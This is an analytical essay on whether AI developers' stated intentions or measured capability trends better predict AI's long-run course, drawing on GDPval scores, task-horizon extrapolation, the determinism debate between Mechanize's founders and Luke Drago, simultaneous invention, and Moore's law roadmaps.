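# Stated Developer Intentions and Capability Trends as Predictors of Long-Run AI Trajectories

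## What forecasters mean by intentions, trends and trajectories

Long-run forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) try to predict, ten years or more ahead, what AI systems will be able to do, which kinds of system companies will build, and what people will use them for. They can start from what AI developers say they are going to do, or they can measure how quickly AI systems have been improving and assume that the improvement will continue. These two kinds of evidence sometimes support different predictions, and forecasters then have to decide which deserves more weight.

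One current example is whether, in 2036, people will do most office work with AI's help or AI systems will do it in their place. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has said it wants the first. In *Built for broad benefit*, its leaders Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote, "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want." They called that future unfulfilling and dangerous, and described AI as a means for people to pursue their own goals. On X, Altman also promised tools to "augment and elevate" people, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI*.

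In OpenAI's own study, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), professionals compared AI models' spreadsheets, slide decks, design files and other work with that of experienced people in the same occupation. The best model won or tied in 47.6% of the comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* later reported 84.9% for a newer model. Someone who extrapolates from that rise would instead expect systems that can produce a large part of an office's output without the office workers.

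Both forecasts could come true, since a system able to replace a worker may end up helping one. So before asking which source is more reliable, it helps to specify what each is evidence for.

### Kinds of statement

A *stated intention* is what a developer publicly says it will build, do or refrain from doing. Some are much more specific than others. A *target* is a result with a date. In its post *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI gives March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, a system that would do much of the work of AI research. A *spending plan* specifies an amount. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, by a count that Tom's Hardware published after their first-quarter results. A *purpose* is what a system is for, such as helping people pursue their goals, which has no date or number attached. A *commitment*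 limits what the developer may do. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

A *developer forecast* is what a developer expects to happen, whether or not the developer intends to bring it about. Developers often state forecasts and intentions in the same paragraph. In June 2023, Fortune (2023) quoted Altman on future AI tools: "Someday they'll do 10-minute tasks, and then they'll do an hour task." This is a forecast about progress in general, and it can't be checked because "someday" sets no date.

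These categories are easy to confuse. Altman and Pachocki list the automated researcher among OpenAI's goals without giving a date. They mention March 2028 only in describing an "internal belief" that AI systems "may" by then be doing a significant fraction of the company's research alongside its staff. If AI is doing a third of that research in April 2028, the belief will arguably have come true, but the goal will not have been met. Anyone scoring OpenAI's predictions therefore has to decide beforehand which statement to score.

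Spending plans differ somewhat from other stated intentions because a company that spends on the wrong thing loses the money. For this reason, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) counts capital investment among the inputs that have real predictive value. Language models drafted most of this review for the research organisation RAND, and RAND staff checked it.

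### How a capability trend is made

A *capability trend* is a series of measurements over time of what the best AI systems can do. GDPval shows that even one of these measurements involves many choices.

Patwardhan and colleagues picked the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US output, then chose 44 well-paid occupations in those sectors, keeping only those in which at least 60% of the tasks were digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their actual work; a typical task takes an expert about seven hours. For a subset of 220 tasks, other professionals from the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, taking over an hour per comparison on average. The researchers sampled each model three times per task and had three people grade each sample. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which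 its work beat or matched the human's. The trend comes from plotting the scores of successive models against their release dates. For OpenAI's models, scores rose roughly in a straight line.

*Trend extrapolation* means extending a fitted trend beyond the data. For a straight line the arithmetic is short:

$$\text{score}(t) = a + b\,t$$

where $a$ is the starting score and $b$ the gain per month. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT-5 stacks up to humans*. About 15 months separate it from Claude Opus 4.1, the model that scored 47.6%. That makes $b$ about 2.3 points a month, which would put the best score near 75% a year later. GPT-5.5 reached 84.9% in less time than that. (Two points from two different companies make a poor trend, and OpenAI reported the later score itself, so the miss shouldn't be taken too seriously. The method is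 the same with more points.) The same line passes 100% after about two years, and no model can win more than every comparison, so at some stage the line has to bend. The formula contains no information about when.

New models do not always extend the trend. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the firm's own adaptation of GDPval. On the usual Elo scale, which turns head-to-head results into ratings, that gap means Astra would win about 44% of the time. Astra also took far fewer steps per task, 24 compared with Sol's 45. Its lower score may therefore reflect less effort rather than less ability, but it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

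Other trends are exponential. A *task horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. If the horizon is $h_0$ now and doubles every $D$ months, then after $t$ months it is

$$h(t) = h_0 \cdot 2^{t/D}$$

Small errors in a fitted growth rate compound over time, and this is a separate problem from whether the growth continues at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the horizon is one hour today. After two years it reaches 16 hours if it doubles every six months and 64 hours if it doubles every four, a noticeable but manageable difference for a planner. After ten years it reaches about a million hours in the first case and about a billion in the second. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, recall that in 1904 the historian Henry Adams started from the doubling rate of coal extraction, applied his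 law to human thought, and concluded that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or sooner.

Extending a trend predicts only the quantity that was measured. GDPval tasks come with full instructions and allow one attempt. They exclude physical work, proprietary software, communication between people and most tacit knowledge, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less context. A 100% win rate would therefore not mean that a model could do the whole job.

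### Three questions inside one word

AI's *trajectory* is its path over ten years or more. It covers when capabilities arrive, what kind of systems developers build, and what people use them for. Sarma and colleagues draw a similar distinction between capability, deployment and the transformation of society. They report a survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but expected the full automation of labour only in 2116. Wording explains some of this 69-year gap, but not most of it, because framing effects can move such estimates by ten to fifteen years.

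A predictor can be good for one of these questions and nearly useless for another. The GDPval series is decent evidence of *when* models will match experts at producing self-contained documents. It is much weaker evidence of *what kind* of system will do so, since the same model can run in a chat assistant or an agent that works unsupervised. Capability can even mislead forecasters about *what use* people will make of AI. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) compared two predictions of how many work tasks AI could speed up with the tasks for which people were using Claude. Both predictions exceeded usage in every major occupational group. Some workers were surely using a competitor's model, so the true gap is smaller than the measured one, but a forecaster who inferred use directly from capability would probably have overestimated it.

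OpenAI's stated purpose doesn't help predict dates. It should help predict what kind of system OpenAI will build, because OpenAI decides that. It is less helpful for predicting how the system will be used, because customers decide that too. Neowin reports that King, the maker of Candy Crush, laid off developers who had just finished building internal AI tools for designing game levels faster, and replaced them with the tools. King's management chose how to use the tools, whatever anyone had intended them for. By contrast, OpenAI's chief economist, in remarks carried by BusinessGhana, took the GDPval scores to mean that workers could "offload some of their work" and move to more valuable tasks. The scores are compatible with both his reading and the layoffs at King.

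*Technological determinism* is the view that physical constraints and economic incentives, not choices, fix which technologies appear and in what order. For people who accept it, developers' stated intentions matter little to any of the three questions. On this basis, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) call the choice between assisting tools and full automation a "false choice" in *The future of AI is already written*. Luke Drago rejects that conclusion in *Technocalvinism*.

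### What "predicts better" means

One source of evidence predicts better than another if forecasts based on it have smaller errors. The comparison requires forecasts of the same outcome, recorded in advance and made at the same *forecast distance*, which is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about.

The error in a date forecast is the gap between the predicted date and the actual one. For yes-or-no questions, forecasters commonly use the Brier score, $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the probability someone gave and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster trusts OpenAI's stated purpose and gives 80% to "in 2036 most office use of AI assists a worker", while another trusts the GDPval trend and gives 30%. If the statement turns out true, the first scores 0.04 and the second 0.49. One such result proves very little, so the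 comparison needs many questions. It also needs someone to define "assists" in 2026.

Each condition prevents a particular kind of unfair comparison, usually an unintentional one. People can always find a curve that fits after the fact, and they remember the bold targets that companies hit. A trend extended six months ahead will look more accurate than a five-year plan because six months is easier to predict. The requirement that both forecasts concern the same outcome is the hardest to meet. OpenAI's target concerns an automated researcher, whereas a task-horizon trend concerns the length of tasks, so comparing them requires a rule for what task length counts as an automated researcher, and that rule introduces its own errors. If a developer promised something for 2025 and still hasn't delivered it, the error is at least the time elapsed since the target date, and excluding the case as "unresolved"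 makes the developer's record look better than it is.

Nobody can yet run this test on long-run forecasts of AI. Sarma and colleagues name the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses, and the best-known task-horizon series begins with models from 2019, so a ten-year extrapolation from even its earliest points could not be checked before 2029. Forecasters have only short-run evidence about AI and long-run evidence about other technologies. Applying either to AI in the 2030s requires an extra assumption, which may be wrong.

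### The older dispute in military intelligence

Intelligence analysts have long argued over whether to judge a rival state by its capabilities or by its intentions. According to the theory on this subject, an observer should ignore a state's peaceful statements as "cheap talk," because an aggressive state can make them as easily as a peaceful one. The observer should look instead at costly signals, such as disarmament or a treaty that limits what the state can do.

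Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) tested whether governments reason this way. She went through more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on three cases: British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. Intelligence services inferred intentions mostly from weapons counts. Political leaders relied much more on personal impressions, including those from private conversations with the other side's leaders, and they often disagreed about whether a costly action was evidence of intentions.

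In Yarhi-Milo's British case, forecasts based on military readiness varied in accuracy. In April 1938 the Chiefs of Staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. That November the British military attaché in Berlin, also reasoning from military readiness, correctly expected war in the autumn of 1939. Neville Chamberlain drew on Hitler's personal assurances, which were worthless. These examples shouldn't be used to rank the kinds of evidence, because Yarhi-Milo studied which evidence observers used and explicitly left aside whether they judged intentions correctly. She also found that intelligence analysts reasoned in a circle, assuming something about Soviet intentions in order to project Soviet forces and then inferring intentions from the projected forces. An AI forecaster who extends a trend to 2036 risks similar circular reasoning, because the projection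 usually assumes that developers will keep wanting to spend.

Bick and Potter (2026), in *Recalibrating U.S. Intelligence Strategy for an Uncertain Global Order*, want American analysts to give leaders' public statements more weight. They think such statements are a durable guide to long-run aims but a poor guide to timing and means. For example, Vladimir Putin described his aims in Ukraine for years but lied about the invasion days before it. If that carried over to AI, developers' stated purposes would deserve more trust than their stated targets. But Bick and Potter argue from cases in which leaders carried out their threats, and they don't count the threats that came to nothing.

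The comparison with AI developers is inexact in several ways. Satellites can find armies in their garrisons, but a company can keep its best model in-house for months, so its capabilities may be harder to see. Analysts of the Soviet Union wanted to know its intentions, while an AI forecaster wants to know the outcome and cares about intentions only as evidence. The largest difference is that developers publish their aims and often want people to believe them. A government planning an invasion gains from surprise, but a company planning a product needs investors, recruits and customers to expect it, so it has much less reason to hide a plan and some reason to announce one too early.

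## The case for relying on capability trends

If competition decides which AI systems companies build, a forecaster has little reason to study what any one company says it wants. Barnett and colleagues make this argument more bluntly than most. They founded Mechanize, a company that works towards automating the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. They have a commercial interest in people believing that full automation is coming, which is a good reason to check their examples but doesn't make the argument wrong.

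They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still gets to the bottom. Civilisations, they say, will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses. The argument behind the picture has four premises:

1. Each technology depends on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before people had learned to grind lenses.
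2. Once the earlier technologies exist, somebody soon builds the next one, and often several people do so independently.
3. When a technology quickly gives its users a large economic or military advantage, those who refuse it fall behind those who adopt it. Bans can delay such a technology but can't prevent it.
4. AI that does whole jobs will have this kind of advantage over AI that assists workers.

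If all four hold, one developer's wish to build only assistive tools makes no difference in the long run, because another developer will build AI that replaces workers. OpenAI's statement that it doesn't want to automate everything would then be evidence about OpenAI but little else. Barnett and colleagues do expect AI to assist workers in the short run, while its abilities are limited, so for the next few years their forecast matches OpenAI's stated purpose.

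Hardly anyone disputes that technologies depend on earlier ones. Drago, who wrote the most detailed reply, accepts this but points out that the dependencies leave much of the order of development open. For example, software for defending computers doesn't depend on first inventing better software for attacking them, so people choose which to work on.

### Inventions with more than one inventor

Most of the historical evidence concerns simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that still produces the world's aluminium. In the 1930s Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany independently built jet engines. Barnett and colleagues date the first runs to April 1937 for Whittle and, reportedly, March 1937 for von Ohain. Von Ohain's design was the first to fly, in 1939. If either man had given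 up, the world would still have had jets at about the same time.

Kelly (2010) drew a similar conclusion from 1,546 cases of parallel discovery mapped by the psychologist Dean Simonton. On this view, inventors are nearly interchangeable. Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* goes further, citing surveys of hundreds of significant technologies which found that two or more teams independently invented almost every one at nearly the same time.

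A list of inventions that several people made independently can't show how common this is, because nobody compiled the matching list of inventions with only one inventor. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy looked for studies that had counted both. Structural biologists deposit almost every protein structure in a shared database before they publish, so the database shows when two teams were working on the same one. This happened for 2.9% of proteins. A 1966 survey of scientists implies a similar rate, about 2.5% per project. For American patents, Clancy estimates a rate of only 0.02%.

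He then asks what would happen if the discoverer had dropped the project. If the chance that someone else publishes the idea in any given year is $p$, the chance that nobody does so within $n$ years is

$$P(\text{nobody in } n \text{ years}) = (1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 2–3%, the chance that the idea is still missing after twenty years is 54–67%. So for an ordinary paper, it matters a great deal whether a particular person does the work. But important ideas attract more people. The most popular group of proteins drew nearly 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If $p$ were 10% for an important idea (Clancy's illustration, not a measurement), the chance that it is still missing after twenty years would fall to 12%.

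In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter took about 190 important inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline and looked for rival efforts. He found them in 105 cases (55%). In 72 of those cases (38% of the whole list), more than one effort succeeded or nearly did. The 55% figure is generous, since it includes Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent for a kind of transistor, which he almost certainly couldn't have built with the materials of his day. But even the 38% figure may understate how replaceable inventors are, because people stop trying once someone else has succeeded.

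AI that can do office work is about as widely anticipated as an invention can be, and many companies are trying to build it. By Clancy's reasoning, it is like the proteins whose structures everyone wanted to solve. This part of the case seems strong, because if one company withdrew, another would very probably build such a system.

How soon an invention follows once it becomes feasible is less certain. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports Brian Potter's attempt, using Claude, to work out how early people could have made each of a wide range of inventions. Most could not have come much earlier than they did. The aeroplane, for example, became feasible in the late 1880s, once engines were light and powerful enough, and the Wright brothers flew one in 1903. A historian can reasonably call that delay of about fifteen years short, but a delay that long could make a 2026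 forecast about 2036 wrong.

Barnett and colleagues give a much shorter delay for AI itself. They infer from the chip maker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. This example treats computing power as the only prerequisite, but somebody also had to decide to spend that much of it on one language model. Drago notes that Google had earlier published its research on the transformer, the design behind these models, when secrecy might have been more profitable, and that donors who expected no return had funded OpenAI as a nonprofit. He thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. Nobody can check that estimate, but the two-year gap can't refute it, because most of those choices came before the gap began.

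### "Someone will build it" and "it will be built this way"

Simultaneous invention is stronger evidence that someone will build a thing soon than it is about the form the thing will take. Hall and Héroult are the strongest example of inventors arriving at the same form, since both dissolved aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and ran a current through it. But Carl Gustaf Patrik de Laval invented one type of steam turbine in 1882, and Charles Parsons invented another in 1884. Clancy concludes that there is a lot of redundancy in the most important ideas "but not in the details."

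He also describes how scientists' work diverged when politics separated them. During the First World War, the titles of papers from the two sides grew less alike every year. After the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for 20 years to a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. Companies competing for the same customers probably diverge less than mathematicians do, but these cases make it hard to believe that each problem has only one route to a solution.

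Barnett and colleagues also cite an older example as evidence of a fixed form. When Hernán Cortés arrived in Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for over 10,000 years, yet they also had irrigation, street grids, currency and standing armies. The essay lists the wheel among the inventions that distant civilisations developed independently. Drago replies that Mesoamericans knew the wheel and put it on children's toys, but had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. They had no carts or wagons even though the Maya built paved roads, one of them over sixty miles long.

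Some historians explain this by the lack of animals to pull carts. Drago isn't persuaded, since people could have pushed handcarts, and the Incas loaded llamas but didn't harness them to anything. The point about handcarts is fair, but he doesn't estimate how much labour they would have saved on local terrain. Either way, the wheel is evidence against the claim that a useful technology follows almost automatically once people have the idea. It is weaker evidence against the claim about large advantages, because a cart with nothing to pull it may not have offered one.

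*No True Scotland* collects more premodern cases of this sort and takes them as a sign that technology can follow more viable paths than people assume. It also questions whether these cases matter for the modern era. Ideas now spread in days, and rivals watch each other closely. The same doubt applies to the Aztec street grids, so a forecaster of the 2030s should probably give little weight to either.

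In AI, assisting a worker and replacing one seem more likely to be two uses of the same invention than two different inventions, since one model can do both. Simultaneous invention is therefore a reason to expect the capable model, but it doesn't show how people will use it. To conclude that full automation will follow, Barnett and colleagues need their premises about competition.

### Technologies that people have refused

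Barnett and colleagues take seriously two familiar cases that seem to contradict those premises. The United States nearly stopped building nuclear power stations, and no country permits cloning people as an ordinary practice.

They answer that a technology is easy to refuse when something else works about as well for nearly the same price, as coal and gas did in the case of nuclear power. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many countries built and stockpiled them despite international efforts to stop their spread. The distinction is good, but the history of nuclear weapons only partly supports it. Nine states have them today, while others that could have built them, such as Japan and Germany, have chosen not to, partly because American protection served as a rough substitute. No state has used one in war since 1945. This history is therefore better evidence that somebody will build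 such a technology than that everyone who can will, and it is poor evidence about whether they will use it.

They answer that cloning would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that it became feasible only about one generation ago. That seems right, so cloning can't yet count as evidence for either side.

The other examples are failed attempts at control. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but people smuggled the designs out. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and promoted a chip with a government back door, but the effort collapsed within five years. In all of these cases, governments were trying to restrain other people, whereas the AI question also involves developers restraining themselves. If governments failed, a single company presumably has even less chance of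 holding back its rivals. But all the examples are failures, and a fair test would need a list of restrictions chosen without regard to how they ended.

Some independent support for the competition premise comes from political science. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that countries adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion, and that leaders do more to speed adoption when competition between states is stronger. This supports Barnett and colleagues' argument, but it also means that the incentive varies in strength, so anyone forecasting AI from incentives also has to forecast the rivalry between states.

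Their rule about substitutes could also undermine their own conclusion. If a worker with a good AI tool performs nearly as well as an AI system alone, for nearly the same price, then by their reasoning societies can refuse full automation as they refused nuclear power. Their conclusion therefore depends heavily on how much better or cheaper full automation will be. They argue that the difference will be huge, using the example of cleaning rooms. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a manufacturer can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once.

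Drago thinks assistive AI could stay competitive. It has more potential customers than automation does, so its makers get feedback faster and can cut costs sooner, and a model trained on one person's own knowledge might beat a general one at some tasks. (He has a commercial interest as co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is building such models.) He admits that the advantage may not last, because once many people have lost their jobs, they can no longer pay for tools that help them work. Neither side measures the gap between assistive AI and automation. The robot example seems stronger for standardised work, where adding a person mostly adds cost, than for work that depends on knowing a particular client or office.

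### Changing the incentives

Drago's best historical example is renewable energy. For a long time, solar and wind power could not compete with fossil fuels. Governments subsidised them anyway because of climate change, manufacturers learned to make the equipment more cheaply as they produced more, and renewables now compete on cost. The incentives in 2026 are therefore partly the result of what people intended decades earlier. Drago also cites the Apollo programme, where a government paid for a technology well ahead of any market.

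Solar power spread widely only once it was cheap, which fits Barnett and colleagues' claim that people adopt whatever gives an advantage. But the subsidies changed which energy source became cheap first, which counts against their claim that technologies arrive in roughly the same order regardless of choices. That order is much of what a forecaster looking ten or twenty years ahead has to predict.

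Even people who accept most of the determinist picture can doubt that it settles the important questions. *Water Above the Ocean* is by a self-described technodeterminist who thinks that how a society produces things shapes what it is like. The essay compares AI with the end of the British Empire. Britain was always going to lose its large colonies, but Canada became independent slowly and peacefully, while in India hundreds of thousands of people died. Someone who predicted only independence would have been right about both countries but missed most of what mattered to the people living there.

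Tudge and Schmitt (2026), in *Acting Upon Us*, write that scholars of science and technology have conclusively rejected technological determinism, defined as the idea that technology alone shapes society. Barnett and colleagues mostly make a different claim, about which technologies appear, so the rejection doesn't answer them.

### What would count against the argument

Drago calls the position "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who is saved. His most serious charge is that nothing could refute it. If people leave a feasible technology unused, a determinist can say that it offered no decisive advantage, and if they adopt it centuries later, that it was inevitable all along. Drago also points out that the essay narrows its claim partway through, from technologies in general to those that give a large advantage.

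The charge is fair to the essay as written, because Barnett and colleagues don't say how to measure an advantage before seeing who adopts it, or how long a delay may last. Both gaps can be filled. Suppose that in 2030 independent tests find that AI agents prepare company accounts with no more errors than accountants who use AI tools, at a tenth of the cost, and that several rival firms and countries can build such agents. The argument then implies that agents working alone will take over most of this work within, say, ten years. If assisted accountants still do most of it in 2040 and their firms haven't lost customers, that is evidence against the premise about competition. If laws have kept the agents out of every large economy for those ten years, that is also evidence against the premise, because it implies that such laws fail.

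The ten years are arbitrary, but some limit is necessary. An argument that permits a delay of any length makes no prediction about 2036.

Drago also objects, less convincingly, that people who really thought automation inevitable wouldn't need to recruit anyone. He compares them with Marx, who declared the revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet calling for it. But Barnett and colleagues say openly that people can hasten or delay automation, so recruiting engineers is consistent with their view. By their own account, then, the date depends on what people choose.

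### Incentives and fitted curves

People often merge the claim that incentives determine the outcome with the claim that a fitted curve predicts it. Barnett and colleagues argue for the incentive claim, and their essay contains no fitted curve and no date for full automation.

The difference is easy to see with the task-horizon formula. If the horizon is $h_0$ today and doubles every $D$ months, it reaches a chosen length $H$ after

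$$t^{*} = D \,\log_2\!\left(\frac{H}{h_0}\right)$$

months. Take an invented starting point of one hour and a threshold of 2,000 hours, about a working year. That requires eleven doublings. At four months each they take under four years, and at twelve months each they take eleven. A forecaster who trusts the curve has to pick one of these. The incentive claim is compatible with both, and with a date in 2090.

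So incentives can determine the eventual outcome even when the trend curve gets the timing wrong. If companies still want longer horizons but run short of chips, electricity or money, each doubling will take longer. A new method can also make progress faster than the curve predicts. Someone in 1885 could have been quite sure that people wanted cheaper aluminium and would eventually find a way to make it, but could not have predicted from past prices that this would happen in 1886.

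Incentives give trend extrapolation some support, because competition is a reason to expect companies to keep spending, and few people would expect the trend to continue without that spending. A trend in the *best* available system also doesn't depend on any one company. On GDPval, the early score came from an OpenAI model and the much higher later score came from an Anthropic model. If OpenAI had stopped in between, the best score might well have been the same, but a forecast based on OpenAI's plans would have failed completely. This independence from any one company is probably the best practical argument for preferring trends, and it doesn't require the future to be predetermined.

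This argument requires the developers to be independent of one another, as Whittle and von Ohain were. But only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and they buy chips from the same supplier and answer to some of the same governments. Drago adds that few researchers can push the field forward, citing Meta's reported offer of over a billion dollars to one of them. One company's change of mind might hardly affect the curve, but if most of them changed their minds together, the curve would bend. Earlier measurements would not have helped anyone predict this, because they all come from years when every leading developer intended to go faster.

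## The case for relying on what developers say they will do

If the leading AI developers did change their minds together, they would know about it months before any benchmark score moved. The case for listening to them starts from that delay and has four steps:

1. People make capability trends. They decide how much computing power to buy, what to train and which results to publish.
2. They decide these things well before outsiders can measure the outcome.
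3. So developers know something about the next few points on the curve that the earlier points don't contain.
4. Their public statements pass some of that knowledge on.

Barnett and colleagues could accept the first three steps, since they expect another company to replace any that drops out. The fourth is the easiest to doubt, because a company can know its plans and still mislead everyone about them. But a statement can also be informative without relying on inside knowledge, because it may describe money the company has already spent or lead other companies to act on it.

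### What insiders know first

Gordon Moore's forecast about computer chips is probably the best-known trend extrapolation in technology, and he made it partly with inside information. In 1965, while at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, he calculated the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component. That number had been doubling every year, and he projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975, which proved about right. Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, notes that Moore's graph had only five points and that the last came from a product Fairchild hadn't yet released, so an outsider would have had only four. Moore estimated that he was "a year or two" ahead of most people.

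Ten years later, inside knowledge misled Moore. Flamm's *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (2004) describes how he split the growth since 1960 in the number of components on a chip into three factors: smaller features had multiplied the number by 32, larger chips by 20, and clever design by about 100. He expected little more from clever design because, according to Mollick, he knew that companies were developing memory chips made of charge-coupled devices, which would leave designers almost no wasted space to save. So he forecast that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to about two by 1980. But the new memories failed because natural background radiation disturbed them. Without the last gain in density that they would have brought, growth slowed almost at once to the rate Moore had forecast for 1980.

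For a ten-year forecast, a year or two of advance knowledge changes little. If a developer has an unreleased model whose task horizon is twice that of the best public one, the starting value $h_0$ in the task-horizon formula doubles. That moves every predicted date earlier by one doubling time $D$, perhaps four or six months, as long as the growth rate stays the same. Knowing that a developer had decided to stop training larger models would matter far more, because that could change the growth rate.

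### Money that a company can't get back

Building a data centre makes a company more likely to carry out its plan. Before construction, the cost of training a very large model includes the building and the chips. Once that money is spent, only the running costs affect the decision, so a project that looked too expensive may now look worthwhile. Hiring has a similar effect, because managers know that people who joined to build an automated researcher may leave if the company drops that goal.

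An announcement about spending can help a forecaster even when the company knows nothing special about the technology, because spending is evidence of what the company wants and also helps determine what it will do later. This is one reason to take the large capital budgets of 2026 more seriously than speeches.

Spending commits a company to having computing capacity much more than to using it for a particular purpose, though. A company can switch the same chips from assistive tools to automation, or rent them out. Chips also wear out or become obsolete. Spending commitments are therefore useful evidence of how soon capable systems will arrive over the next few years, but a poor guide to what kind of system people will use in 2036.

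### Who set the pace of Moore's law?

Published goals can also coordinate independent companies. To make a new generation of chips, a manufacturer needs new lithography machines, which print the circuits, along with many other new tools and materials from different suppliers. A supplier gains little by finishing its part years before the rest. If everyone expects the next generation in three years, each company has reason to aim for that date.

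Flamm thinks this happened in the chip industry through the 1980s. Nothing in physics required the pace of Moore's law. He suggests that companies kept to it because they believed their competitors would, and probably not because it would otherwise have been the most profitable pace. He calls this a "self-reinforcing expectations mechanism." Moore came to a similar view. He grew comfortable with the name "Moore's law" once it had become "something that almost drove the semiconductor industry," in words van Gerven quotes in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*.

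American chip makers already had a research consortium, SEMATECH, half funded by the Defense Department, when they began putting their expectations in writing in 1992. Their national roadmap was a shared timetable for the technologies that future chips would need. According to the National Research Council's *International Technology Roadmaps* (2004), hundreds of scientists and engineers from universities, industry and government worked on the roadmap, which looked about fifteen years ahead. Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998, and the international version continued until 2016, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan.

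Whether all this predicted the trend or produced it depends on the period. For the first ten years it was a prediction, because a forecast can't fulfil itself if nobody acts on it. Moore told an interviewer that even in 1975 he didn't think anybody was planning a business around it, and the phrase "Moore's law" first reached general readers in 1977. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a business history, instead presents the law as a tool that Moore designed to sell chips and beat rivals. Intel, which he co-founded in 1968, depended on other companies to develop equipment on time, so he and his associates promoted the law and set up the roadmaps. The two accounts disagree about his motives, but both are compatible with the law having little influence before 1975 and a great deal later.

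The roadmaps allow a small comparison between stated plans and past trends. Flamm reports three cases, each concerning the interval before the next generation of manufacturing technology:

| Year of roadmap | What the industry planned | What past intervals suggested | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Three years | Three years | The 250-nanometre generation came a year early |
| 1997 | Two years | Three years, over the long run | The 180-nanometre generation came online in 1999, in line with the plan |
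| 1999 | A return to a slower pace | Two years, going by the latest generations | The 130-nanometre generation came in 2001, after two years |

The plan and the trend made the same error once, and each was more accurate than the other once. Three cases at a forecast distance of two or three years aren't enough to rank the two sources. They are evidence against the simplest explanation, that the roadmap set the pace, because chip makers twice moved faster than they had jointly planned. Perhaps each company treated the published date as the latest acceptable one and tried to beat it. Flamm also mentions growing competition from South Korea and Taiwan. He doubts that anyone can separate the effect of the joint research from the effect of announcing a faster schedule.

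Part of the law's steadiness came from how people measured it. Mollick argues that Moore's law was several laws in succession. Moore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to about two, but people settled on the later figure, about 26 months, only once they could see how fast chips were improving. Moore also plotted only chips near the limit of what manufacturers could make, and he left a gap for 1965 to 1968 because he found none. His Intel co-founder Robert Noyce reprinted the graph in popular articles without explaining this, which made growth look more regular than it had been. Anyone who cites Moore's law as proof that technological trends continue by themselves is therefore relying on a curve shaped partly by planning and partly by the choice of data.

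AI developers publish separate goals that are less detailed than the chip roadmaps. A chip designer or a power company can't work out from OpenAI's date for an automated researcher what to deliver each year. Suppliers may still expand in response to such goals, but the effect is probably weaker. A 1984 American law also helped the chip makers by partly exempting research consortia from antitrust rules. To the extent that published goals do coordinate AI companies, stated intentions and capability trends are not independent evidence, so a forecaster shouldn't count agreement between them as two confirmations.

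### Human choice and company statements

The roadmaps are evidence against technological determinism, since an industry discussed its own pace of progress and changed it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make rejecting determinism central to their view of AI as a "normal technology". In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan describes how a new capability reaches the public. Researchers first develop a method, such as the language model. Companies then build products with it, such as a code editor, individuals start using the products, and eventually people adapt what they do. He stresses that the gap between models and products is big, and that tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful.

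The social effects are even harder to predict, because they arise from interactions between people and technology. As evidence, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites AI companions, which surprised most observers, and the manipulation of elections by AI, which many people thought was imminent but which hadn't happened when the guide appeared. These surprises count as much against forecasts based on developers' stated purposes as against forecasts based on capabilities.

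The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects instead that determinists treat humanity's ability to make collective choices as fixed. Humanity coordinates badly now but could improve, and a civilisation that acted more deliberately could choose which technologies to develop. He expects a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who build technology that makes human labour worthless. However, he also extrapolates a trend, towards more deliberate societies, without measuring it, which weakens his argument.

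None of these writers defends trusting what companies say. Someone can believe that people will choose how AI develops and still regard OpenAI's account of its purpose as marketing. If societies do learn to steer AI, the choices that matter may be those of legislators, courts, unions and customers, and a forecaster would need to study their intentions too. Rejecting determinism removes only one reason for ignoring developers' statements and doesn't make those statements reliable.

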